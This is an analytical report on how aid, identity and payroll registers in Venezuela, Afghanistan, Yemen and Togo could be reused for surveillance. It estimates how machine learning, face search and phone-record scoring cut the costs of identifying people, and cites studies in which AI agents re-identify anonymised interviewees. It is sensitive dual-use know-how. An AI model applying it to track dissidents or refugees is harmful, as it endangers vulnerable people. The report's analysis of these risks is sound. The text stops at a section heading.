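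### A welfare card that recorded who voted

In 2017 Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela introduced the Carnet de la Patria, or "fatherland card", which people used to get subsidised food and cash bonuses during an economic collapse. The same government also put the card to political use, so no register changed hands. At the May 2018 presidential election, ruling-party supporters set up booths near polling stations where card holders could have their cards scanned after voting. Maduro had spoken of a prize for people who had their cards scanned.

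The journalist Angus Berwick reported later that year that the Chinese company ZTE had helped to build the card's database, which had fields for party membership and whether the holder had voted. The scan recorded turnout but not the choice on the ballot, though hungry voters who weren't sure what the state could see may have been afraid to vote against the government. Venezuela already had political lists, notably Maisanta, which recorded people who had signed against President Hugo Chávez. The new card added a regular reason for people to present themselves to the state. The case owes little to machine learning, since a scanner and one more database column were enough to turn a benefit card into a record of loyalty. It does show a foreign vendor supplying skills that a struggling state lacked.

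### Afghanistan's abandoned databases

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they took over a state where foreign donors had spent years building up biometric records. *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published by Human Rights Watch in 2022, examines what became of six of these record systems. Human Rights Watch interviewed 12 Afghans who knew the systems, including six judges, along with five foreign researchers, three UN staff members and two US military officers.

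| System | Whom it covered | What is known of Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| National identity card (e-Tazkira) | Afghans who applied for the electronic card | The Taliban run the ministry that holds it; no confirmed search |
| US military biometric database (ABIS) | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including detainees and staff of US projects | The Taliban reportedly captured handheld scanners that store some profiles |
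| Afghan biometric database (AABIS) | Soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Soldiers and police, with details of relatives and character witnesses | Accounts conflict |
| Intelligence service payroll | Staff of the former spy agency | A former official said the Taliban had seized equipment; unverified |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges and their families | Judges were convinced of it; unconfirmed |

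These were identity, military and payroll systems, not registers of aid recipients, and several were meant from the start to identify people for security purposes. The closest link to welfare is that Privacy International's *Afghanistan* lists people who had received microloans among those in the US military database. The Afghan case is therefore mainly evidence of what can happen when an enemy obtains a register, and only weak evidence about the repurposing of emergency aid records.

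The strongest testimony that the Taliban used the equipment comes from a former military commander. They detained him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with an American handheld device that he recognised from his training. He said they threatened to kill him if the scan confirmed that he was military. It found no match, and they let him go.

Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* argues that the failed match could mean someone had prevented misuse of the data. The device may also simply not have held the commander's profile. The US officers said the devices could store at least several thousand profiles, while the full American database covered millions, so a search on one device without a connection to the rest would miss nearly everyone. The commander's escape is therefore weak evidence of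 whether the Taliban could get into the larger systems.

He also saw fighters at checkpoints comparing people's names and faces with lists and photographs of former soldiers and police, which needed no biometric equipment. Journalists had reported in 2016 and 2017, before the Taliban ran the government, that their fighters were stopping buses and using biometric devices to find and kill members of the security forces. Privacy International notes that it is not clear where they got the data. An armed group without ministries or a tax office could apparently run a one-to-many search at the roadside, so weak administration doesn't rule out this kind of identification.

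The evidence on judges is more circumstantial. One, known for her work on domestic violence, fled before Taliban members searched her home. They then went to her mother's house, an address the judge said was held only in the Supreme Court's payroll system. This suggests they used the payroll data, but a neighbour or former colleague could also have known the address. Other judges shared a message from a Telegram group about a colleague in Bamiyan whom officials arrested when he tried to renew his passport. Members of the group said his fingerprints had helped to identify him as a judge. All six judges believed the Taliban were using the payroll system to find people, but none had seen them do it.

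Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* overstates this evidence when it reports that Human Rights Watch had confirmed Taliban control of the payroll data and of the army and police biometric systems. Human Rights Watch said in general terms that the Taliban controlled systems holding sensitive data, but its account of the individual systems is full of gaps and secondhand reports. The killings and disappearances are much better documented. Human Rights Watch counted 47 former members of the security forces whom the Taliban had killed or forcibly disappeared between mid-August and the end of October 2021, but it did not establish how many, if any, the Taliban had found through a database.

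#### False occupations and missing servers

Some Afghans had protected themselves years earlier by lying about their work. A former deputy commander in the armed forces gave his occupation as farmer when he applied for the electronic identity card, and five of the judges also hid their profession. Aziz Rafiee, the head of a civil society group, had called himself a student instead of an engineer on an older paper form. This worked only where officials accepted what people told them. An officer could pose as a farmer on an identity card, but not on his employer's payroll. If the Taliban had been able to link the two lists by fingerprint, they would have discovered the lie.

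The Afghan army and police payroll, which held fingerprints, iris scans, home addresses and the names of relatives, is especially important. An unnamed former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to it. A UN Development Programme staff member reasoned that the data belonged to the Afghan government and that the Taliban were now the government. Former officials said the servers were in the interior and defence ministries in Kabul.

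In March 2022, however, a former government adviser gave Human Rights Watch a different account. He had spoken to technology officers at both ministries and to a senior employee of Netlinks, the Afghan company that managed the system. All of them said ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and they believed the US government had taken the servers out of the country. This account deserves somewhat more weight than the others because it is more specific and comes from people close to the system. It is still secondhand, and neither the US government nor Netlinks gave a substantive answer.

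If this account is true, thousands of soldiers and police officers owe their safety to the last-minute removal of their records. That would be a poor model for protecting other registers, because it depended on a foreign power that had access to the machines, saw the collapse coming and cared about these records in particular.

The Taliban were also short of technical skills. A person familiar with one of the systems said the Taliban had detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it, to force the company to keep it running, and that the company refused. A court administrator told one judge that the Taliban had ordered him to hand over his password to the criminal case system. A weak state that inherits a database can get into it without expertise by threatening someone who has a password, but it still needs engineers when something breaks. The camera network that the Taliban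 later built in Kabul is a separate system, and nothing in these accounts connects it to the old registers.

### Yemen's seized offices

In Yemen, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, wanted to register aid recipients biometrically so that food would reach the people on its lists. The Houthis, an armed movement that holds the capital, Sana'a, and much of the north, resisted. They ran the areas where people most needed food. In June 2019 the WFP suspended part of its aid there after talks on preventing theft and diversion stalled. UN News' *UN food agency begins ‘last resort’ partial withdrawal of aid* quotes a spokesman who said the two sides had yet to agree.

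In a briefing for its executive board, the World Food Programme described plans to feed 12 million people in Yemen instead of 8 million, and said it would consider a wider suspension if the authorities rejected biometric registration. An authority that profits from diverted food has a reason to refuse, and so does one that distrusts a foreign agency's database of its population. Either way, the people who stood to lose their food had little say in whether their fingerprints should be scanned.

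Six years later the Houthis began taking the agencies' equipment. On 31 August 2025 they raided the Sana'a offices of the UN's food, health and children's agencies and detained 11 employees, according to *Houthi forces raid UN food and children's agencies in Yemen's capital* (Magdy, 2025). The Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies (CIHRS) heard that the raiders demanded named members of staff, confiscated laptops and servers, and searched people's phones. The Media Line's *Houthis Detain Dozens of UN Staff in Sana’a* describes another raid, in which a UN official said the Houthis took phones, servers and computers.

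In January 2026 the Houthis entered at least six unstaffed UN offices and removed telecommunications equipment and several vehicles, according to Reuters' *UN says Houthi seizure of telecom gear threatens Yemen aid* (2026). A day earlier, a UN official had said that WFP was ending the contracts of all 365 of its staff in Houthi areas, according to Arab News' *UN says Yemen’s Houthis seized telecoms equipment, vehicles*.

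It is not publicly known whether any of these machines held recipients' records, or whether the Houthis could read them if they did. That would depend on encryption and on where each agency kept its files. Some aid systems don't store biometrics centrally, but a laptop in a field office can still hold a distribution list with names, villages and phone numbers that would open in an ordinary spreadsheet program.

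So far the documented victims are the people who ran the aid operations, not those who received the aid. Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026) reports that on 23 August 2026 the Houthis sent at least six detainees for prosecution, including a UN employee, a UN consultant and three people who had worked for aid and civil society groups. Ali Ahmad's *How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen’s humanitarian lifeline* (2026) reports that Mohammad Al-Shami, a UN human rights worker, died after more than two years in Houthi custody. The Houthis needed only a staff list, which any employer has, to find these people.

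## Tests and prices: which steps of reuse machine learning has made cheaper

Reusing a tidy typed list, as in Perth, needs no machine learning. Reuse takes more work where records are on paper or sit in lists that don't match, and there software might give a weak state something it lacked. A simple model separates the costs:

total cost = fixed cost of the system + (people covered × cost of digitising, linking and searching each record) + (people flagged × cost of human follow-up)

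The fixed cost is what a government spends on computers, scanners, cameras, licences and engineers before it handles any records. It is about the same for a thousand people as for a million. The processing cost, which covers digitising, linking and searching records, grows with the number of people on the register. Follow-up is whatever a human does about each person the system flags, such as comparing two photographs, phoning a village head or driving out to make an arrest.

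Machine learning mostly lowers the cost of processing. It can raise the cost of follow-up, because a government that can search cheaply may be tempted to search everyone, and errors will flag innocent people. An officer may spend as long on a wrong flag as on a right one.

### The price of following a suspect

In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled that police had carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed the car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, practical difficulty had protected privacy more than law had. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) measured that difficulty in dollars.

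An FBI agent costs about $50 an hour, based on yearly pay and benefits of about $131,000 and 2,600 working hours. Following a car unnoticed takes five cars with an agent in each, which costs $275 an hour including fuel. With a beeper, a short-range radio transmitter hidden on the target's vehicle, two agents in one car can do it for about $105 an hour. A GPS tracker takes four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, plus a $40 monthly fee. Over 28 days that comes to $240, or 36 cents an hour, about 1/770 of the hourly cost of using five cars. Phone companies charged between $30 and $2,800 to report a phone's location for the same period.

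The beeper saved much less than GPS did because two agents still had to stay on duty. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts should find a privacy violation whenever a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, though they admitted that the tenfold threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

The estimates leave out the price of equipment and the time agents spend reviewing the results. Leaving these out makes sense for a court considering one more suspect, since the FBI already has equipment and analysts, but a weak state may have neither.

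### Reading paper registers

In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well software reads an old printed register. They used the 1912 and 1921 editions of a directory of US doctors, which together have about 290,000 entries. They compared five automated methods with a version in which a contractor had typed every entry twice, a standard way to catch mistakes.

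The best single method used a commercial service to turn the page images into text, then a script written by AI coding agents to pick out names, towns and dates. It recovered about 97% of the typed records. Combining its output with that of a language model that looked at the pages directly raised this to about 98%. Processing charges for the commercial service and the language model came to about €0.03 a page, while the typists cost €14.70, 490 times as much. Like Bankston and Soltani's figures, this comparison leaves out some of the most expensive inputs, here engineering, review and development time.

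The percentages measure agreement with the typists, whose own error rate is unknown. A single error can also affect many entries. The directory lists doctors under town headings, so a program that misses one heading puts every doctor under it in the wrong town. In a camp register that lists families under their home villages, the same mistake would give a whole page of families the wrong origin.

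Printed English is also much easier for software to read than handwriting in a less common script. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), which describes a system for analysing archives, reviews the harder cases. In a test on 18th-century Russian texts, 12 models showed promise but tended to make the text look older than it was. *CHURRO* (Semnani and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on 155 historical collections in 46 groups of languages, is more encouraging for small languages. According to *Quid est VERITAS?*, it reads such documents more accurately than commercial products at a fraction of their cost. It has three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it small enough for an office to run on its own hardware.

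Historical collections are an imperfect guide to a ration list filled in with a ballpoint pen at a camp gate. If the training data barely covers a script, people who can read it would first have to type out examples, though this takes far fewer typists than copying the whole register.

### Matching misspelt names

Counting the letters that differ between two names cannot match "Tony" with "Anthony". Newer software uses language models that have learned from large amounts of text which names go together. *EnsembleLink* (2026) describes a program that makes a short list of likely matches for each record, then uses a second model to rank them. It needs no examples of correct matches, which clerks would otherwise have to prepare. On four tasks, including matching election candidates to voter records and matching the names of political parties across languages, it was more accurate than both fastLink,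 an established statistical program, and a method that used the commercial model GPT-4o-mini.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports results for matching two lists written in different scripts. The program normally converts names to Latin letters for the parts that compare spelling. Skipping this step lowered its F1 score by at most about three points out of 100. F1 combines the share of the program's matches that are right with the share of true matches it finds. A government could therefore link lists in two alphabets without staff who know how to convert one into the other.

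How much work checking takes depends on the kind of error. In a test on North Carolina voters, almost every mistake happened because the program had the right person on its short list but ranked someone else higher. A clerk who looks at the list can correct that. With names in different languages, the right person was more often missing from the list, so a clerk would have to start the search again. In a test on place names, nearly all the failures came when the program had only a name to go on. Recording birth year, village and relatives is good practice for an aid agency, but it also gives the software much more information for finding a match.

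### Searching for a face or a fingerprint

Once a database of faces or fingerprints exists, one more search takes almost no time. The company Tech5 reported a search time of 0.0 seconds, rounded, on five million fingerprint records, according to Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark*.

Accuracy now limits one-to-many search more than speed does. The main independent tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' software on photographs the companies have never seen. In 2023 the French company Idemia's software found the right person among 12 million police mugshots 99.88% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its newer software made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry on the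 harder task of matching visa and border photographs.

Face recognition software now works on pictures much worse than mugshots, which are well lit and show people facing the camera. In *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), Patrick Grother of NIST reports adding his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and having ten programs search for him. They ranked him first from pictures taken years apart, one of them in shadow and another with his head turned 90 degrees. He says that, with caveats such as twins, a search will always succeed if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is reasonable. Errors remain with very poor images, long-term ageing, injuries and children. Errors with children matter for aid registers, which cover whole families and may stay in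 use for years.

A face recognition system can miss someone who is in the database, or it can match a stranger to someone who is, an error NIST calls a false positive or false alarm. The operator sets a threshold for how alike two faces must look, and raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses.

#### Error rates by region of birth

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how the institute measures both errors for different groups. The database contains medium-quality border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults. NIST searches it with 858,098 better photographs from application offices, some of people in the database and some of people who are not. It groups everyone by sex and by four regions of birth. The South Asian group includes people from Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Myanmar, and the West African group includes those from Nigeria,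 Ghana and Sierra Leone.

In one program, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for eastern European women, and 19 times as common for West African women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of the European women. These raw figures partly reflect how many people from each group are in the database, since a larger group offers more chances of a false match. After NIST adjusted for this, one program still falsely matched West African women about 60 times as often as European women, and another about four times as often.

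So the choice of program matters. A ministry that relies on the seller's recommended threshold may be using one that suits a different population, and its officers would then get far more false alarms than the seller promised. NIST recommends testing the system on local people and setting the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. Testing takes trained staff and a large set of photographs, and the stricter threshold makes the system miss more of the people the police are looking for.

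Poor photographs mainly cause misses, but they can also cause false matches. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel image scoring as a strong match for a different person. Police often don't use a threshold and instead have the system return a fixed number of faces, perhaps eight, for an officer to review. If the person they are looking for is not in the database, all eight are wrong, and only the officer's judgement protects the people shown.

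Fingerprint searches are older and more accurate. Idemia's software missed three in every 10,000 people in a search of 1.6 million images, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. The company says this is five to ten times better than in 2012.

### Naming people in anonymous records

Agencies often remove names before they share data. Long before language models existed, ordinary statistics could re-identify people in such data if it was arranged in neat columns. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites older research which found that postcode, birth date and sex alone are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Identifying people from free text, such as case notes or an interview about why a family fled, used to require a human investigator.

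Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents, language models that can search the web and act on what they find, could replace a human investigator. They collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details and asked an agent to identify each one. It named 226 correctly, got 25 wrong and gave no name for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where a human might need hours. These users had not been hiding their identities, so the agent would probably succeed less often with people who are.

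Wen and Li (2026) ran a more controlled test in *AgentDoxx*, using 822 invented interviews. They based each interview on public information about a real person, so they knew the right answer, but left out the name. The five best of 15 set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases and took between 41 and 258 seconds on average. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a company's rules against such use would not stop a government.

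Masking names and places with standard software did little. In a sample of 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved before masking, at least one still solved 85.3% afterwards. Replacing telling details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but it made the records untrue. A duty to de-identify data, like the one South Africa imposed on its tracing records, therefore protects people poorly if officials delete only the names and keep the rest of each person's account.

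The gain over older methods is smaller for data in tables. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. In the test that provided the least information about each person, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching program.

Most of these results concern people with a public life online. Wen and Li's agents nearly always succeeded once a web search had returned a page about the right person, and failed mostly because no search found one. Few Rohingya farmers have such a page. A security service could instead compare the text with its own files. In another experiment, closer to this case, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. With the system set so that 99% of its answers were right, language models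 raised the share of people found from 0.1% to 45.1%. In a harder test on Reddit film discussions, the share was 2.8%. Everyone in both tests had a true match in the other set. Most refugees are not on any list of suspects, and the fewer true matches there are, the larger the share of the software's answers that will be wrong.

### One million households

Suppose a government holds a paper register of a million households, one page each, and wants to look up every head of household in a second, digital list. The lists share no identity number. Clerks cost €2 an hour, including supervision, and work 1,800 hours a year.

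Without machine learning, one clerk types each form in four minutes and another types it again. A clerk then spends three minutes finding the person on the second list. Computers and a data-entry program cost €50,000.

With machine learning, clerks photograph each page in half a minute. Software reads it for €0.03, the price in the doctors' directory test, and links it for €0.01. Clerks retype one form in ten, once, because handwriting is harder for software to read than print. They also check one link in ten, taking three minutes for each. Scanners, servers and engineers cost €100,000. All these figures except the €0.03 are assumptions for illustration.

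| Cost | Clerks only | Model with clerks checking |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Photographing pages | None | €17,000 |
| Reading or typing, with corrections | €267,000 | €43,000 |
| Linking, with checks | €100,000 | €20,000 |
| Total | €417,000 | €180,000 |
| Clerks' time | 102 years | 11 years |

The model cuts the total by a little more than half, far less than the 490-fold gap in the directory test. That test compared the cost of software with a European research team's typing bill for crowded pages, and it left out set-up and checking.

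The saving depends heavily on wages. If clerks cost €25 an hour and nothing else changes, the clerks-only route costs €4.6 million and the model €640,000, so the richer state saves about €4 million, compared with €237,000 for the poorer one. If the poorer state has to pay foreign contractors €340,000 for the set-up instead of €100,000, it saves nothing.

Follow-up can easily cost more than the processing. If the linking flags one household in 200, officers have 5,000 households to visit. At €20 a visit for officers and fuel, that costs €100,000, more than the €80,000 cost of photographing, reading and linking the entire register. Halving the number of wrong flags could save much more than the €20,000 saved by halving the price of the software.

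### What is still expensive

It is therefore doubtful that weak states save the most money by using machine learning, but more plausible that they gain the most from needing fewer staff. A state that can't find a hundred literate clerks for a year may be able to find eleven, and so do a job it couldn't do before. Similarly, in re-identification, two hours' work by an investigator on €2 an hour would cost about as much as Lermen and colleagues' agent, but a poor state may not have anyone who can do the work.

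The tests support much of the objection that weak states also lack the other inputs. Dahl and colleagues used cloud services that need a reliable internet connection. They also ran an open-weight model on a local server, and even with free text-recognition software, its recovery rate was only a few percentage points below that of their best method. Running the model locally makes a connection less necessary, but the server still needs steady power and someone to repair it. Librarians also had to photograph the books again before the work could start, because the public scans were too poor.

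Commercial software can also disappear. The researchers used Google's model gemini-2.0-flash in January and February 2026, and Google shut it down that June, so nobody can rerun their method exactly. Face search software also needs regular replacement. Grother compared photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. A ministry that buys a system with a donor's one-off grant and never updates it will get worse results than those in published tests.

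Clean data has not become cheap either. Software can read "farmer" on an Afghan officer's identity form perfectly and still be wrong about him.

Aid agencies sometimes pay for the missing inputs. The joint refugee register in Bangladesh, for example, was digital from the start. A government that obtains such a register avoids most of the costs behind the objection, but it also needs machine learning less, because there is no handwriting to read and fingerprint matching is an older technology. The new software should matter most to a government that still holds paper lists but has at least one office with power, engineers and a working contract with a supplier. A capital city may well have such an office even where the provinces don't.

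Software replaces officers less than any other input. None of these tests makes it cheaper to drive to a village, so a state with few vehicles can visit only a few of the people it flags and must wait for the rest to come to a checkpoint or ration counter.

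## Field experiments: scoring a whole population from phone records

The best evidence that software can rank a long list of people in a poor country without informers or local officials comes from emergency aid. In 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, paid cash to villagers whom a model had identified as poor from their phone use.

### How Togo chose whom to pay

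Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, on 8 April 2020, after lockdown orders had stopped many people from working. The government had no social registry, the list of households and their living conditions that many countries use to distribute benefits, and its last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. But it did have a voter register, updated in late 2019, with the home area and occupation of 3.6 million adults. Officials used it to find informal workers, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers, in and around the capital, Lomé. People applied by dialling in from any mobile phone, and those who qualified received about $20 a month as mobile money. The government built all this in a few weeks, according to *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer* by J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes.

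Using a voter register to pay aid repurposes its data, though few recipients would mind. Each application also created a new link between records by tying a voter's home area and occupation to a phone number.

Later that year the government and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, extended Novissi to the countryside. They had money for only 29% of the people who registered there. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped choose the recipients, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

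The researchers first looked for the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative districts. An existing model, trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries, had estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square of Togo from satellite images. The researchers averaged these estimates for each canton, giving more weight to populous squares.

To choose people within those cantons, the researchers obtained call detail records from both of Togo's phone companies, along with logs of mobile data and mobile money. Over two weeks in September and October 2020, interviewers reached 10,701 phone users and asked about their households and possessions. A formula turned the answers into an estimate of daily spending. The researchers computed about 1,000 measures of each person's phone use, such as the number of contacts, the distance travelled between masts and the share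 of calls made at night. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate spending from these measures and applied it to every subscriber on the two networks, which had 5.83 million active numbers that year. Registered voters from the 100 cantons qualified if the model estimated that they spent less than $1.25 a day, and payments began in November.

### How accurate the scores were

The model's estimates had a correlation of between 0.41 and 0.46 with measured spending, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This moderate correlation is too weak to reveal much about any one person's spending, but strong enough to rank a large group of people.

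The researchers also report the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of poor people who qualify against the share of better-off people who do as officials loosen the cut-off. A lottery would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The phone model scored 0.70 in the rural cantons, which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen poor person and a randomly chosen better-off person about seven times in ten. Paying everyone in the poorest districts, the main alternative, scored 0.59 to 0.64.

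Even so, the model missed 53% of the people it was meant to find, the poorest 29%. The other methods available to the government missed between 59% and 78%. These figures come from simulations on survey data, because the pandemic prevented a follow-up survey of who had been paid.

Machine learning worked clearly better than ranking people by how much they spent on calls and texts, which gave an AUC of only 0.57. But when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision, the share of chosen people who were among the poorest, fell by 10% to 14%. That erased most of the gain over choosing by district. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network a year earlier.

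### Afghanistan, Bangladesh and later programmes

Researchers first tested the method as a way of choosing aid recipients in Afghanistan, under the government whose databases the Taliban later inherited. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) studied 535 households in some of the poorest villages in Balkh province. Village meetings and home visits had already identified the "ultra-poor" among them. Using six months of phone records, a model identified these households nearly as accurately as a survey of possessions did. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped fund the study, though nothing in it concerns security.

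The result held only if households without phones were automatically counted as poor. When the researchers ranked those households last instead, the method did little better than random selection.

A larger trial in southern Bangladesh was less encouraging. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 5,006 households in the district that hosts the Rohingya camps. The survey was part of a GiveDirectly programme that paid about $300 each to 22,000 households.

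| Where researchers tested the model | Share counted as poor | AUC, phone model | AUC, household survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, nationwide | 29% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Balkh, Afghanistan | 27% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh | 21% | 0.61 | 0.82 |

In Bangladesh the researchers also asked people in private how well off their neighbours were. The answers gave an AUC of 0.66, slightly better than the phone model. A state with a network of informers may therefore gain little accuracy from phone records, though it would not have to question people.

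Phone records are much cheaper per household than village meetings or surveys. For the Afghan programme, the researchers used typical costs from other countries: $2.20 per household for village meetings, $4.00 for a survey visit and almost nothing for phone records. Surveying all the roughly 126,000 households the programme screened would have cost about $500,000. In Bangladesh the actual costs were $2.33 for meetings and $1.25 for a short survey. The phone method still needed a detailed survey of 5,000 households to train the model, which cost $46,600, so it saves money only when there are many people to screen.

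The saving also depends on not asking people for consent. In the Afghan study, the researchers estimate that collecting consent in person would cost almost as much as a full survey visit, an expense a security service would skip.

GiveDirectly has since used the approach elsewhere. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* reports that a 2025 pilot in the Malawian city of Mzuzu cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half, and cut operating costs by 40%. J-PAL's affiliates developed the method, so it is not a neutral source. The same report says that Novissi's platform is now a central part of a World Bank project to build a permanent welfare system in Togo. The platform has therefore outlasted the emergency it was built for, although its purpose is still aid.

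### Who held the records, and who had none

The researchers kept the phone records away from the government. *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Togo study, sets out the terms in a supplement. The researchers replaced each phone number with a code and kept the files on secure university servers. Only researchers whom an ethics committee had approved could see the records or the poverty scores. The government received only the list of SIM cards that qualified for payment.

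The people interviewed by phone had agreed to let researchers match their answers to their phone records, but the millions of other subscribers whom the model scored had not been asked. The supplement suggests that future programmes let people opt in or out, and warns of "function creep".

The terms for using phone data were stricter in Bangladesh. The researchers had consent from every household whose records they used, and phone company staff ran the code that turned the phone logs into statistics, so the researchers never saw the logs.

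It isn't known whether anyone tried to bypass either arrangement, so we can't yet say that either one held. Both also restricted the researchers more than the state. The phone companies still have the logs, and a government that can force them to hand over records doesn't need the university's copy.

The system excluded people without phones. In rural Togo, 71% of men but 33% of women owned a phone in 2018 and 2019. Of the phones used to apply for the rural programme, 27% had no recent activity from which to compute a score. People missing from the phone records lose out on aid, though their absence would protect them in a manhunt. Paying aid by phone weakens this protection because it gives people a reason to get a phone and use it. J-PAL credits Novissi with more than 170,000 new mobile money accounts.

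### From finding the poor to finding suspects

Togo's experience shows that a poor state can have most of its phone users scored within months of a crisis if outsiders do the work. The modellers came from foreign universities, and the World Bank paid for the phone surveys. The Togo case does not show whether the same method could find dissidents.

One reason to think the method could be used for policing is that nothing in the software is specific to poverty. An analyst could keep the same phone measures and replace only the column that records who is poor with one that records who has been arrested. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo and found that about 1,000 labelled people were enough for a reasonable model. Many police forces have more than 1,000 names of people they regard as troublemakers.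 The paper also found that plain call and text records, which every phone company keeps, did almost as well as all the data combined.

Phone records may also reveal more about politics than about poverty, since they show who talks to whom and who was near a protest. The Togo team built a second model, closer to police work, that estimated whether each of the 5.83 million subscribers lived in one of the 100 poorest cantons. It used the records of 1.1 million people whose home canton was known because they had applied to Novissi. Its AUC was 0.90, much better than the poverty model's. But only 68% of the people interviewed from the resulting list said they lived in one of those cantons, though some were unsure which canton they lived in.

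The main argument against using this method to find dissidents is that the training labels would be unreliable. Researchers can measure poverty by asking a random sample of people what they own, but people have good reason to lie about dissent. A model trained on arrest lists would learn to find people who resemble those already arrested, including anyone arrested by mistake or out of prejudice. The police would also have no way to check the model, whereas the Togo team could test theirs on people whose circumstances they had measured.

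The four-country comparison gives further reasons for doubt. The models predicted lasting wealth fairly well, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.59, but barely predicted income, food security or mental health, which can change quickly. Joining an opposition group is often a recent change too, so phone habits may not reveal it. Accuracy also fell when the researchers looked only at towns or only at villages, because people within each group were more alike. A security service usually wants to tell one student from another, which is harder than telling a farmer from a civil servant.

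Suspects can also adapt by leaving their phones at home, borrowing a neighbour's or buying a new SIM card. Novissi's applicants had little chance to game the programme, because it was a one-off and chose people by a formula they couldn't see.

### The false-alarm calculation

Even a very good model would struggle with rare targets. Suppose a country of 8 million people has 2,000 whom the security service wants to find, and a model catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else:

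- correct flags: 2,000 × 0.70 = 1,400
- wrong flags: 7,998,000 × 0.01 = 79,980

About one in 58 of the model's flags is correct. For half of them to be correct, the model could flag at most one in every 5,700 innocent people.

This imaginary model is also far better than the real ones. If the scores of wanted people and everyone else follow bell curves of the same width, catching 70% of wanted people while wrongly flagging 1% of the others implies an AUC of about 0.98. The Togo model's AUC for poverty was 0.70, and a model with that AUC would do much worse.

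| Model | Wanted people flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,400 | 80,000 | 1.7% |
| AUC of 0.70, wrongly flags 1% | 110 | 80,000 | 0.1% |
| AUC of 0.70, set to catch 70% | 1,400 | 3.3 million | 0.04% |

Poverty scoring avoids this problem because many people are poor. When 29% of people count as poor, even random selection picks a poor person 29% of the time.

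### Why a careless government might use it anyway

The first model in the table is wrong about 57 of every 58 people it flags. A court would throw out such a list, but a government that doesn't answer to courts may still find it useful. Picking people at random would find one wanted person in 4,000, so the model makes the search about 70 times more efficient.

The list could also serve as a first filter. Suppose the service runs a second check, such as whether the phone was near a banned rally, which also catches 70% of wanted people and wrongly flags 1% of others. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, 980 wanted people and about 800 others remain, so more than half of the people flagged are wanted. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap because a taxi driver, for example, has many contacts and passes many rallies.

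How the government uses the flags matters as much as how accurate they are. Visiting 80,000 homes would cost €1.6 million at the €20 a visit assumed in the earlier cost model, and few weak states have enough officers to do it. But the government could refuse flagged people passports, stop their aid or send them threatening texts at almost no cost per person. Innocent people would suffer most of the harm, and some officials might welcome the fear this spreads. These punishments could also backfire, because people who expect to be punished whether or not they oppose the government have less reason to stay quiet.

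There would be far fewer false alarms if a government were targeting a large group, such as people from a rebellious region with a fifth of the population, instead of 2,000 individuals. It would also have plenty of reliable labels. In Togo, the poverty model relied heavily on where people made their calls, and the share of calls from particular districts was among its strongest predictors. A government might not even need a model, since counting the days on which a phone connected in each district would show roughly where most people live.

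## Identification systems now in use in Myanmar, Afghanistan and elsewhere

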